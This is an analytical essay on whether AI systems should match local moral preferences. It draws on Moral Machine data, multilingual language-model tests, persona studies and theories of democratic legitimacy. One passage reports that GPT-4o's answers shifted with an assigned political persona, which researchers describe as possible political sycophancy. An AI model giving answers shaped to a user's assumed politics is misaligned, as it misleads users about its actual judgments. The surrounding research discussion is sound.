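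Minorities would have more protection if they could veto policies. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which options a society should consider acceptable. Under the simplest of its veto rules, a group can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and rank a large enough share of the other policies above it. A group with 10 percent of the voters can block roughly the tenth of the policies that it ranks lowest.

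Their preferred version compares the size of the group with the number of people who approve of the policy. If everyone outside a group of *s* people approves, in a population of *n*, the group can block this share of the options:

v(s) = s / (n − s)

A 10 percent minority can then block about 11 percent of the policies, and a 30 percent minority can block about 43 percent. As a group approaches half the population, the share of policies it can block approaches 100 percent, so no policy that a majority opposes can pass.

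Dong and colleagues also checked how often simple majority approval accepts a policy that the simplest veto rule would have let a minority block. This happened in 37 of 60 tests with survey data on who should receive kidneys, but in none of 60 tests with Moral Machine data. The second result is weak evidence about small minorities, because those tests had only 137 voters, and a group that makes up half a percent of a population might not appear among them.

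A veto also does little to protect very small groups. If there are 100 policies, a group with 0.2 percent of the voters can't block even the worst one on its own. Homeless people might well be such a group. Since the rule measures how strongly people object, regardless of their reasons, a prejudiced minority could also use it to block a policy of equal treatment.

### Why agreement among groups doesn't settle the matter

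When Awad and colleagues split the Moral Machine players by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion, no preference changed direction. Players with incomes below $10,000 a year and players with incomes above $80,000 both favored people of higher status. If rich and poor lean the same way, it is hard to say that one is imposing its view on the other, so the data might seem to show that there is no oppressed minority to protect.

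But the survey didn't identify many of the groups that majorities have mistreated. According to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), the question about religion used a scale from "not religious" to "religious", so researchers can't tell a devout Muslim in France from a devout Catholic. Race, disability and homelessness are not among the six characteristics. Since most of the respondents were under 30, many of those with low incomes were probably students, whose lives differ greatly from homeless people's.

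Awad and colleagues also made these comparisons across all countries together, so a minority could lean the opposite way in one country without changing the worldwide result. More representative samples would only partly solve this. Bigman and Gray's British sample of 1,503 people included 55 black people, which is roughly proportional to black Britons' share of the population, but all 55 could object to a policy without noticeably changing the result.

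Even complete agreement between rich and poor would not rule out prejudice, because people can absorb a low opinion of their own group. A poor player who spares the executive may have done so. Such agreement is some evidence that the preference isn't simply the self-interest of the rich, but much weaker evidence that a car should act on that preference.

### Whether a machine would entrench a bias

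Critics worry that a machine would make a bias worse by applying it everywhere and teaching people to accept it. Arithmetic supports part of this worry. National AMCEs for status range from about 0.2 to 0.5, so players spared the lower-status group in about 40 percent of status dilemmas where the bias was weakest and 25 percent where it was strongest. A car that always followed the majority would never spare the lower-status group in these dilemmas, turning a moderate bias in opinion into an absolute rule. A car that reproduced the spread of answers would avoid this.

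Nobody knows whether either car would be more biased than human drivers. Awad and colleagues note that drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they faced a dilemma, and that survivors may not have realized they did. Many drivers in an emergency probably have no time to notice whether a pedestrian is rich or poor. If so, even a car that perfectly reproduced people's considered choices would introduce new discrimination.

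The claims about wider social effects are mostly conjecture. Ng and Kasneci suggest that a robot's decisions, repeated at scale, may lead to unequal access to help. They worry about robots that fail to match local values, but the same reasoning applies to robots that match a local prejudice. Their study measured models' choices, not the effects of those choices on people. The danger still seems more realistic for these robots than for cars, because a hospital robot might choose between patients every day, while fatal dilemmas on the road are presumably rare.

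A machine might also change what people believe. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) suggests that models whose moral preferences vary with the language of the prompt could reinforce stereotypical prejudices in their users. This is plausible, since there is some evidence that moral advice from language models affects people's later judgments. But a change in one person's answers after a conversation doesn't show that a whole society would become more prejudiced. Researchers could test the larger claim by measuring opinion before and after a system is introduced, and comparing the change with that in a similar region without the system.

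Uniformity also has an advantage, because a biased rule shared by every car would be much easier to find and correct than the scattered biases of millions of drivers. Auditors could run the same simulated crash thousands of times, changing only whether the pedestrian is an executive or a homeless person, which they can't do with human drivers. A manufacturer could then correct every car with one update. Savulescu and colleagues also want someone to collect the real decisions of self-driving cars and check them against ethical theory. But if the rule matches what most people prefer, few customers will complain about it, and pressure to change it will have to come mainly from the groups it would sacrifice.

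## What current language models do and what their Western skew proves

Language models already answer moral dilemmas, although nobody deliberately chose most of the preferences they show. Many researchers think the models' judgments tend to be closer to those of Western populations than to those of others, since much of the training text comes from the West. One argument for local matching assumes this Western skew exists. The evidence for it is fairly good for some moral questions, but surprisingly weak for the dilemmas in the Moral Machine.

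### Tests in English

In 2023, Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology put the Moral Machine's dilemmas into words and gave them to four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Each prompt described two outcomes of a brake failure, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better for autonomous driving. He calculated the same nine AMCEs that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. Oh and Demberg later repeated part of his study. Their paper, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), reports that most of the four models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but all except Llama 2 preferred to spare the less fit.

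Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. They measured how far each model was from people with a single number:

D = √ Σᵢ (mᵢ − hᵢ)²

Here mᵢ is the model's AMCE for one of the nine preferences and hᵢ is the worldwide human AMCE. A model that matched the human averages exactly would have a distance of 0. A January 2024 version of GPT-4 was the closest, at 0.6, and small versions of Google's Gemma 2 were the furthest, at about 2.0. The GPT-4o models had distances between 0.9 and 1.0, and Claude 3 Opus had a distance of 1.2.

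Newer versions did not reliably match human preferences more closely. The distance between human preferences and those of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. One update to Gemini 1.5 Flash turned a strong preference for passengers (an AMCE of −0.7) into an equally strong preference for pedestrians (0.7). A carmaker that had tested only the first version could not have predicted how the second would treat pedestrians.

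*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, is the most recent large test and covers 75 model configurations. The distance between a model's judgments and the human averages was roughly proportional to its number of parameters raised to the power −0.10. A model ten times larger was therefore about 21 percent closer, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially small ones. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size, but 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

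No published test on these dilemmas seems to cover models released later in 2026. The figures for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are out of date, and even the newest results come from systems that developers have since replaced.

### What a distance score hides

Two models can be equally far from human preferences in very different ways. If all nine of a model's AMCEs are too high by 0.2, its distance is 0.6. A model that matches people on eight preferences but has an AMCE of 0.9 for social status, compared with about 0.3 for people, also has a distance of 0.6. The second model would spare the higher-status group in about 95 percent of status dilemmas, yet its distance would equal that of the best model in Ahmad and Takemoto's test.

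A model can also get a respectable score without having any preferences. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* reports the typical error per preference (the root mean square error) instead of the total distance. Three models that chose more or less at random had errors between 0.32 and 0.34. With nine preferences, the total distance is three times the typical error, so choosing at random gives a distance of about 1.0. The GPT-4o models scored about the same, even though they strongly favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The measure penalizes preferences that are too strong as well as those that are missing.

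Whether an exaggerated preference is a failure depends on what matching means. GPT-4 saved the larger group almost every time, which suits a car meant to follow the majority but not one meant to reproduce the spread of human answers. The distance score compares the strengths of preferences, so it favors following the majority, though no one has argued for that choice.

### Changing the wording

Oh and Demberg found that Takemoto's software had not balanced the order of the options. In three-quarters of the dilemmas about numbers, the same side of the comparison appeared as Case 1, and in all the dilemmas between pedestrians and passengers, the pedestrians appeared under the same label. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to have moral preferences. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of Llama 2's apparent preferences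 reversed.

They then balanced the dilemmas and asked each question in 16 versions with almost the same meaning. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models in this part of the study, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6 percent of dilemmas. The figure was 1.3 percent for Llama 3 8B and zero for Llama 2. Ahmad and Takemoto used Takemoto's earlier procedure to build their dilemmas, so their results may contain the same flaw, at least for small models that are easily swayed by labels. Part of the apparent benefit of size could be that larger models' answers depend more on the dilemma and less on its formatting.

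Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in these dilemmas, but their results suggest a less sweeping conclusion. They also tested dilemmas that differed in one attribute, and counted an answer as unstable if the model did not make the same choice in all three versions of the question. Random answers would be unstable 75 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were unstable 16 percent of the time for humans against pets, 22 percent for more lives against fewer, 45 percent for status, 59 percent for age and 70 percent for gender.

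The model seems to have fairly stable preferences for saving humans and saving more lives, and almost none about gender. Unstable answers about gender need not be a defect, because a model that is indifferent between a man and a woman but has to name one will choose based on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. The instability is more worrying if a developer reads the resulting AMCE as a value the model holds.

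Most of these tests also discard refusals. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* had to exclude Llama 2 because it blocked every prompt, with replies such as "I cannot make decisions that result in harm or death to any living being". Refusing may be the closest a model can get to choosing equal treatment in this format, though the two are not the same. The tests therefore judge models, like the players of the original game, mainly on the answers they give when they have to pick a side.

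### Dilemmas in a hundred languages

If models had absorbed Western preferences, we might expect them to resemble people most closely in Western languages. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Multilingual Trolley Problems for Language Models*. They machine-translated about 1,000 dilemmas into more than 100 languages and compared the models' answers in each language with those of Moral Machine players from the countries where people speak it.

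An early version of the paper, which focused on GPT-3 and GPT-4, reported that the models matched people most closely in languages such as English, Korean, Hungarian and Chinese, and less closely in languages such as Hindi and Somali. The team called this "language inequality". Korean and Chinese are East Asian languages, so even this result fits poorly with a Western skew.

The final version covers 19 models and 107 languages, and it no longer supports the claim of inequality. For most models, the number of people who speak a language had no significant correlation with how well the model matched them. Jin and colleagues measured mismatch over six preferences, on a scale from 0 to 2.45. For Llama 3.1 70B, the closest model overall, they give these examples:

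| Language | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Luxembourgish | 0.37 |
| Chinese | 0.38 |
| Hindi | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.54 |
| Bosnian | 0.54 |
| Malayalam | 0.54 |
| Maltese | 0.57 |
| English | 0.58 |
| Icelandic | 0.58 |
| Catalan | 0.59 |
| Spanish | 0.68 |

The four Asian and Middle Eastern languages here average 0.49, and the seven European ones average 0.56. These languages are illustrations, not a random sample, and English and Spanish are spoken far beyond the West. Still, the model matches people better in Chinese, Hindi and Arabic than in English, which would be strange if it had a strong Western skew on these dilemmas.

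The correlation with the number of speakers is not a direct test of Western skew either. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Icelandic has a few hundred thousand, so the size of a language does not measure how Western its speakers are. A direct test would compare the mismatch for Western and non-Western countries, using dilemmas translated by native speakers.

*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* used the Moral Machine's own translations in ten languages and gave 6,500 dilemmas to models from five families. The answers varied with the language, but no model reproduced the three moral clusters. In Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Arabic, Llama 3 70B gave more weight to youth and high status than in the other languages, whereas people in the Eastern cluster give both less weight. Gemini 1.0 Pro shifted in the same direction as people on both, though its results for age were very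 uncertain.

The same study illustrates how much results depend on the prompt. It ranks Llama 3 70B last for resemblance to people, while Jin and colleagues rank it among the three best models. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, the model chose to save fewer people over more, pets over humans, lower-status people over higher-status people, and passengers over pedestrians, all of which reverse the human preference. Llama may have interpreted the instruction to choose a scenario as asking whom to save, when the scenarios described who would be hit. The researchers don't test this, and they attribute differences from Takemoto's results to his prompt, which asked which case was "better".

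Results for GPT-4 show a similar discrepancy. Ahmad and Takemoto report an AMCE of 0.4 for sparing women, which means GPT-4 saved them about 70 percent of the time. The early version of Jin and colleagues' paper, which used a version of GPT-4 that Takemoto had also tested, reported an even split between women and men.

A change of language can change a model's answer without bringing it closer to the views of the people who speak that language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares moral reasoning across languages, treats such differences as patterns in a model's behavior, not as evidence of what a community believes. It is also unclear which part of the process the language affects. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the language of a dilemma from the language in which the model reasons about it, using 847 dilemmas from an English-language internet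 forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. The paper warns that a contrast between the two sets can't be attributed to culture alone, because they also differ in source and structure.

### Whether the mismatch is Western

Ahmad and Takemoto found that models put far more weight on saving the greater number than people do, and suggested that this "utilitarian bias" comes from the Western values that dominate training data. But they compared the models only with the worldwide average, so they could not tell whether the models were closer to Western players than to others.

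Their figures for the GPT-4o models make the explanation doubtful. The table lists these figures alongside the approximate range of national AMCEs in the Moral Machine.

| Preference | Range across countries | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.8 |
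| The fit over the less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | −0.1 |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | Over 0.5 |

On most of these preferences, the models fall outside the range found across all countries, including Western ones. They give more weight than people in any country do to whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, and less to whether the pedestrian is young. Their weak preference for the young is, if anything, closer to the Eastern cluster than to the Western one.

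*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* comes closer to a direct test. Its researchers told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to answer 10,000 dilemmas as people of various nationalities, and compared the results with the answers of real players from Western and Eastern countries. They measured the difference with the same kind of distance that Ahmad and Takemoto used.

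| Model | Distance from Western players | Distance from Eastern players |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | 1.10 | 1.18 |

Two of the three models were closer to Eastern players than to Western ones. Western and Eastern players were only 0.17 apart, so a model that copied Western players perfectly would be 0.17 from Eastern players, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's distance from them. Most of what separates these models from people in the East therefore also separates them from people in the West.

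This comparison is limited because the models were playing Western or Eastern characters, it covers three old models, and regional averages hide larger differences between countries. It doesn't rule out a small Western skew, but it shows that a skew can't account for most of the mismatch. More likely causes include the models' tendency to turn moderate preferences into near-absolute ones and the training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant, which may teach it to protect people it classes as vulnerable.

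### Estimating what other people value

The evidence for a Western skew is better when researchers ask models about moral values in general. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with two attitude surveys, the World Values Survey in 55 countries and a Pew survey in 39. The best models agreed closely with the survey answers overall, but there was a clear gap between Western and non-Western regions, which the paper interprets as a consistent regional bias.

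*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with the survey answers of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies than about others, and did especially badly on the Middle East. According to the abstract of the team's full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, GPT models overestimated people's moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

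The survey covered six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked each model how the average person in a country would rate statements about these values from one to five, and repeated every question ten times. To check whether the use of English explained the results, they surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, and prompted the models in those languages too. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

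This is good evidence that models such as GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini Pro misrepresented non-Western morality, though the participants were recruited online and may be more educated and globally connected than most people in their countries. It isn't evidence about what the models themselves would decide. A model, like a person, can be badly wrong about what Moroccans value without making the choices an American would make in a dilemma.

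If a developer tells a model to act as people in Morocco would wish, the model will act on its estimate of what they want. If those estimates are least accurate for countries underrepresented in the training data, such instructions will work worst in the places they are supposed to help.

### Playing a character

Developers often steer a model by giving it a persona, a short description of the person it should answer as. Tao and colleagues found in 2024 that naming a culture in the prompt brought models' answers closer to survey answers in 71 to 81 percent of 107 countries. Those surveys covered general values, and personas worked less well on the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

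The persona study paired opposite characters, such as a conservative and a progressive, and measured how much a model's nine AMCEs differed between them. It made the same comparison for real players from each group.

| Contrast | Real players | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative or progressive | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Western or Eastern | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

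The study's main finding is that models shift more than people do. This holds for politics, where GPT-4o exaggerated the human difference fourfold. It favored high-status people when assigned a conservative persona and low-status people when assigned a progressive one, though real conservatives and progressives both leaned towards high status. The researchers suggest this could be a form of political sycophancy, in which a model gives the answers it associates with its assigned politics.

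Across cultures, the two GPT models shifted about half as much as people did. The results suggest that the models distinguished sharply between an American conservative and an American progressive, but only faintly between a German and an Indonesian. The personas therefore exaggerated political differences, which hardly matter among real players, and understated cultural differences, which matter more. Both errors count as stereotyping because the model replaces a varied group with a simple picture of it.

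A persona can increase the distance it is meant to reduce. Without one, GPT-4o was 0.85 from the average player. When it answered as a progressive, it was 1.16 from real progressives, which is further than a coin toss would be from the average player. An assistant built for progressive users with this persona would have caricatured their preferences.

A developer could avoid some of this by supplying measured preferences instead of a country's name, as the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues does. To test whether this worked, the developer would compare the model's answers with those of local people whose responses it had not been given, one preference at a time and under several wordings. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

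### From a skew to local matching

The argument that a Western skew requires local matching can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. When nobody specifies a culture, AI models lean towards Western moral judgments.
2. Most of the people affected by this lean had no part in choosing it.
3. Imposing such a lean on them is unjust.
4. Therefore, models should match the moral preferences of each culture they serve.

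The first premise is plausible for general values and for what models assume about other people. For example, Dolan's article suggests that a mental health chatbot could put individual boundaries before family loyalty, which would conflict with the values of many East Asian users. The premise is largely unproven for crash dilemmas.

The second premise is true, but it is also true of Western users. Hardly anyone in Ohio or Bavaria chose for GPT-4o to put so much weight on jaywalking, and nobody there voted on it. If the lean is objectionable because the people affected did not choose it, Americans and Germans can make the same complaint as Indonesians. This makes the complaint stronger, because it no longer depends on showing that the lean is Western.

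The imposition is more unjust when people can't see it or can't avoid it. A user can ignore a chatbot's advice about an aging parent if she realizes it reflects one view among several, but a patient can't avoid a hospital's ranking. The third premise is convincing in the hospital and in any setting where people mistake a default for a neutral answer.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that developers should not leave the default unchanged. Suppose a hospital in Nairobi discovers that its ranking model favors younger patients more than Kenyan doctors or patients think is right. The hospital could fit the model to Kenyan opinion. It could limit the model to considerations that people nearly everywhere accept, such as saving more lives. Or it could publish a rule for the model to follow, such as counting age only where it affects the chance of recovery. Each remedy replaces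 an accidental preference with one that somebody has examined, but the premises don't show which remedy is best.

The argument needs a further premise to support local matching, perhaps that a moral default is just only if it reflects the local population's preferences. That premise is close to what the argument was supposed to prove. It also doesn't follow from the objection to unchosen defaults, because a Kenyan who disagrees with most other Kenyans hasn't chosen the majority's preferences either.

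A defender of local matching could reply that the alternatives are Western too. International companies and Western universities write many of the principles for AI, and they may describe their own values as universal. This is a fair concern, and a reason for people in Nairobi to help write the rule. But local matching has the same problem, since researchers at an American university largely designed the survey behind most of these tests.

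The skew argument also assumes that every departure from local opinion is a fault to correct. In Ahmad and Takemoto's test, Claude 3 Opus had an AMCE of about −0.3 for social status, meaning it tended to spare people of lower status. Moral Machine players worldwide favored people of higher status by about the same amount. Nobody affected chose the model's preference, which accounts for about a quarter of the squared distance between its preferences and people's. A developer could remove this preference by making the model ignore status, which most people say they want when a survey offers that option. To match the Moral Machine's answers, the developer would instead have to make the model favor people of higher status.

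## Who has the authority to set the target

When a developer retrains a model to ignore social status, or to favor executives as the Moral Machine's players did, the developer makes that choice for everyone the model affects. People can then ask whether the new target is morally right and whether the developer was entitled to impose it.

Whether a rule is right is a separate question from whether the people who set it had the authority to do so. Suppose a carmaker in California works out the best possible rule for choosing between two elderly pedestrians and one child, and installs it in every car in Colombia without telling anyone. Colombians could agree with the rule and still object that nobody had given the company permission to set it. A parliament, by contrast, can pass a mistaken rule by a fair vote, and citizens who see the mistake may still have reason to obey the rule until parliament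 changes it.

### What legitimacy means

Political philosophers call a rule-maker legitimate if it has the right to make rules that others must live under. Sociologists use "legitimacy" to mean a belief people hold about those in power. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham and defines it as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. People can believe this about a ruler who has deceived them, so their acceptance doesn't prove that the ruler has the right to rule.

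Abiri separates legitimacy from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely. His main evidence that a system can have one without the other is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organize, yet the public came to question why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but can't justify the company having so much power.

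According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), AI developers write the policies that their systems learn to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both started public deliberations about values, but neither has fully incorporated the results into its models.

Who is entitled to set the target matters more when the right moral answer is uncertain. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that someone who knew that a rule was correct could justify imposing it by showing that it is correct. But reasonable people disagree about what AI should do, and about whether these questions have a single right answer. Democratic approaches therefore try to justify a rule politically, on the grounds that the people affected had a say in it.

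### The argument from self-government

Defenders of local matching can argue that people subject to a power should help to shape its rules. Whoever decides which pedestrian a car will hit has power over pedestrians, but Colombians didn't choose the engineers in California and can't remove them. On this view, the engineers have no mandate to set a rule for Colombia, even if their rule is better than the one Colombians would choose. Unlike the argument from humility, this one doesn't depend on the developer having doubts.

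Steingrüber and Baum take seriously the objection that a company selling a product isn't ruling anybody. They accept that a self-driving car that refuses to exceed a certain speed restricts its user, but whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, users who can easily switch to another assistant are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. Keeping several AI systems with different values on the market could therefore prevent coercion, even if experts chose each system's values.

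This remedy helps users but not pedestrians or hospital patients, who bear the risk without having chosen the product. The argument from self-government applies most strongly to them.

However, the argument shows only that a country's people should write the rule, and they may decide not to match their own preferences in dilemmas. For instance, a carmaker that matched German players' preference for sparing the young would break the 2021 law on autonomous driving that Germany's elected legislature passed. Respect for self-government therefore rules out matching local preferences in that case.

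The argument also gives a company little guidance in a country whose government isn't accountable to its people, because following the local statute wouldn't mean deferring to a decision the people had made. A survey might be better evidence of what people want, but it wouldn't give the company a mandate either.

### Why a survey is not a vote

Self-government supports local matching only indirectly, because answering a survey is not a way of governing. In a democratic vote on a law, every eligible voter has an equal say and knows that the result will be binding. Campaigners have time to argue, and the losers can try to reverse the result later. The Moral Machine's players were a self-selected group and didn't have to hear from anyone who disagreed before answering. They were asked what a car should do, not whether manufacturers could act on their answers, so they didn't authorize manufacturers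 to do so.

Better sampling would correct only the first of these faults. If 60 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 Colombians said they would spare the child, pollsters would have an excellent estimate of Colombian opinion. But the other Colombians would not have delegated the decision to those 2,000 people, and the 2,000 would not have known they were making a decision.

Steingrüber and Baum add that crowdsourcing moral judgments is a way to put norms into a machine, and that those norms can come from experts as easily as from the public. Using a crowd therefore doesn't make the result democratic. In the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, for instance, the votes come from computer models of people who had only played a game.

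One argument for popular input is that large groups are good at finding the right answer, but this depends on how reliable each voter is. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. A prejudice that makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right therefore makes a large electorate less reliable than a single voter.

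Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters almost never satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and that a panel of experts could use the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, so people who turn to democracy because they doubt this can't consistently rely on it.

### What the Moral Machine team wanted from a survey

The Moral Machine's creators claim much less for it than their critics suggest. In their Behavioral Scientist article, *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they say that nobody should translate the players' preferences directly into policy or give them to engineers to code into cars. They see crowdsourcing as an addition to the ways officials already learn what the public thinks.

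Opinion polls are expensive to run on a large scale and often don't reveal people's reasons. In the United States, federal agencies invite public comments on proposed regulations, but usually only highly engaged parties know they can comment, and the technical language discourages others. An online game can reach more people, and researchers can vary the dilemmas at random to find out which features influence the answers.

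The team suggests that officials could use the results to break a tie when experts disagree. They think Germany's ethics commission had such a disagreement, which would explain its unclear rule on numbers. Officials who reject a popular preference could also use the results to prepare for the public's reaction. A government in Asia might need to revise guidelines drafted in Europe before adopting them, but the Behavioral Scientist article says it would first need to survey a representative sample of its own people.

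On this account, officials still make the decision and have to answer for it, which avoids the objection that a survey gives no one authority. Using public opinion to break ties gives it more power than the other uses do. This is fairly safe if the experts have already excluded the options they consider indefensible, but dangerous if their disagreement becomes an excuse to skip that step.

### Laws, companies and owners

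A legislature has a better claim to set the target than survey respondents do. Savulescu and colleagues argue that a democratic law can be legitimate even if the public dislikes it, as long as the public takes part in the process, for example by electing the lawmakers. They count the public's preference for a policy as a reason to adopt it, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

| Who sets the target | Claim to authority | Main weakness |
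|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | They show what many people think | Nobody asked them to decide |
| An elected legislature | Voters can replace its members | It can neglect minorities, and few voters choose a candidate over crash rules |
| The developer | It knows the system and is responsible for its safety | The people at risk did not choose it |
| Each owner | People may run their own affairs | Other people bear much of the risk |

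Leaving the choice to owners means nobody would impose a rule on them, but it creates a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose everyone in a town is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian, and owners can set their cars either to minimize deaths or to protect passengers. The table gives invented figures for one person's yearly risk of death per million.

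| Setting on other people's cars | Own car minimizes deaths | Own car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 4 as a passenger + 6 as a pedestrian = 10 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Protect passengers | 4 + 14 = 18 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

An owner who chooses the protective setting reduces their own risk by 3 in a million, whatever other owners do. If everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 15 in a million, when it could have been 10.

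Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments shouldn't leave these settings to the market. They expect that owners who could program their cars to recognize personal features would favor people like themselves, or their own families. Members of a minority would then face mostly cars programmed to spare somebody else. Savulescu and colleagues would accept incentives or even coercion if people won't buy the more ethical car, though people could still avoid a law's requirements by keeping their old cars.

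Letting individuals choose their own settings is easier to defend when the choice mainly affects them. For example, someone who sets a chatbot to discuss retirement from a Catholic or Confucian perspective puts hardly anyone else at risk.

### Reflective equilibrium for a whole society

On the screening view, public preferences help set the target only after someone has tested them. Savulescu and colleagues developed this view into a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), which adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium.

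Rawls's method starts with considered judgments, which people make when they know the facts, understand the interests at stake and have tried to set aside prejudice. They then revise these judgments and their principles until the two fit together. For example, a woman may believe that we should always save the greater number of people, but also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give organs to five others. She could revise the principle to distinguish killing from failing to save, then test it on other cases.

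Two people who start from different judgments may reach different results, which makes the method hard to use for public policy. CREP therefore starts from the judgments of the population, and it aims for a policy that can be justified to many people without settling which moral theory is true. The procedure has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers survey a sample that represents the whole population.
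2. They remove unreliable answers, such as those that change with the respondent's mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant details of wording. They also check that respondents understood the question and had time to think.
3. Where possible, they compare what people say with what people do. For instance, fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women in surveys say that they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 percent of women who receive the diagnosis do so.
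4. Citizens' juries or assemblies discuss the issue, if this is feasible, to clarify what people's answers mean and where their values conflict.
5. Policymakers, working with ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public, test the remaining preferences against ethical theories, principles and professional guidelines.
6. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

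In the fifth step, a preference gains support from each serious theory it fits. The panel should reject a preference that most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases in which some theories support a popular preference and others reject it, but they suggest that the panel could give more weight to theories that capture the public's views.

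Public opinion therefore counts for most when reasonable theories disagree. If theories that usually conflict all reject a preference, that is good evidence against it, however popular it is. When the theories disagree, a panel that ignored the public would have to choose one without being able to prove it right, so a policy that many people already accept has a better claim. Steingrüber and Baum give a similar reason for democratic approaches in general.

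### Verdicts on the Moral Machine preferences

Savulescu and colleagues tried the procedure on three of the nine preferences and added disability, which the game had left out.

| Consideration | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian view | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Save more | Save more | Perhaps equal chances | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Gender | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Reject |
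| Age | Favor the young | Probably favor the young | Irrelevant | Deliberate further; perhaps count only large differences |
| Disability | Depends on its effect on well-being | Perhaps relevant if very severe | Irrelevant | Deliberate further, with better evidence |

The verdict on gender is the best supported, because all three theories support it, as do most people when a survey includes equal treatment as an option.

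The verdict on age is harder to explain. Age and number have almost the same pattern of support, with two theories in favor, one against and most players in favor, yet only number gets a clear endorsement. The paper doesn't clearly endorse age because participants in the study of scarce resources often preferred a coin toss when life expectancies were close. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it depends more on personal judgment than on any rule in the procedure, so another panel could follow the same steps and recommend that cars always spare the younger person.

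They also seem too lenient in the early steps. They worried that the players had chosen to take part, rather than being sampled, but concluded that the data were fairly robust because different demographic groups leaned the same way and the pictures and written descriptions produced similar answers. By their own standard, a preference should survive irrelevant changes in wording. The preference for the young doesn't clearly meet that standard, because support for ignoring age varies widely between surveys that offer equal treatment as an option.

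Savulescu and colleagues would also use ethical theory to shape the survey questions. They think surveys should ask whether people who create a danger should bear more of the risk. Utilitarians would consider only the consequences of such a rule, while contractualists could also appeal to what people deserve. The Moral Machine tests this roughly by including pedestrians who cross on red, which is only one way to be responsible for a crash.

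### Who does the screening

CREP leaves the final recommendation to a fairly small group, which Savulescu and colleagues consider unavoidable when a policy is technically complex. The group has to decide which theories to use. It could choose principles that are widely shared in the population, which would help make the policy legitimate, or theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which would help justify it morally. Savulescu and colleagues favor the second option but want a balance, because the public may not accept a policy based on theories unrelated to its views.

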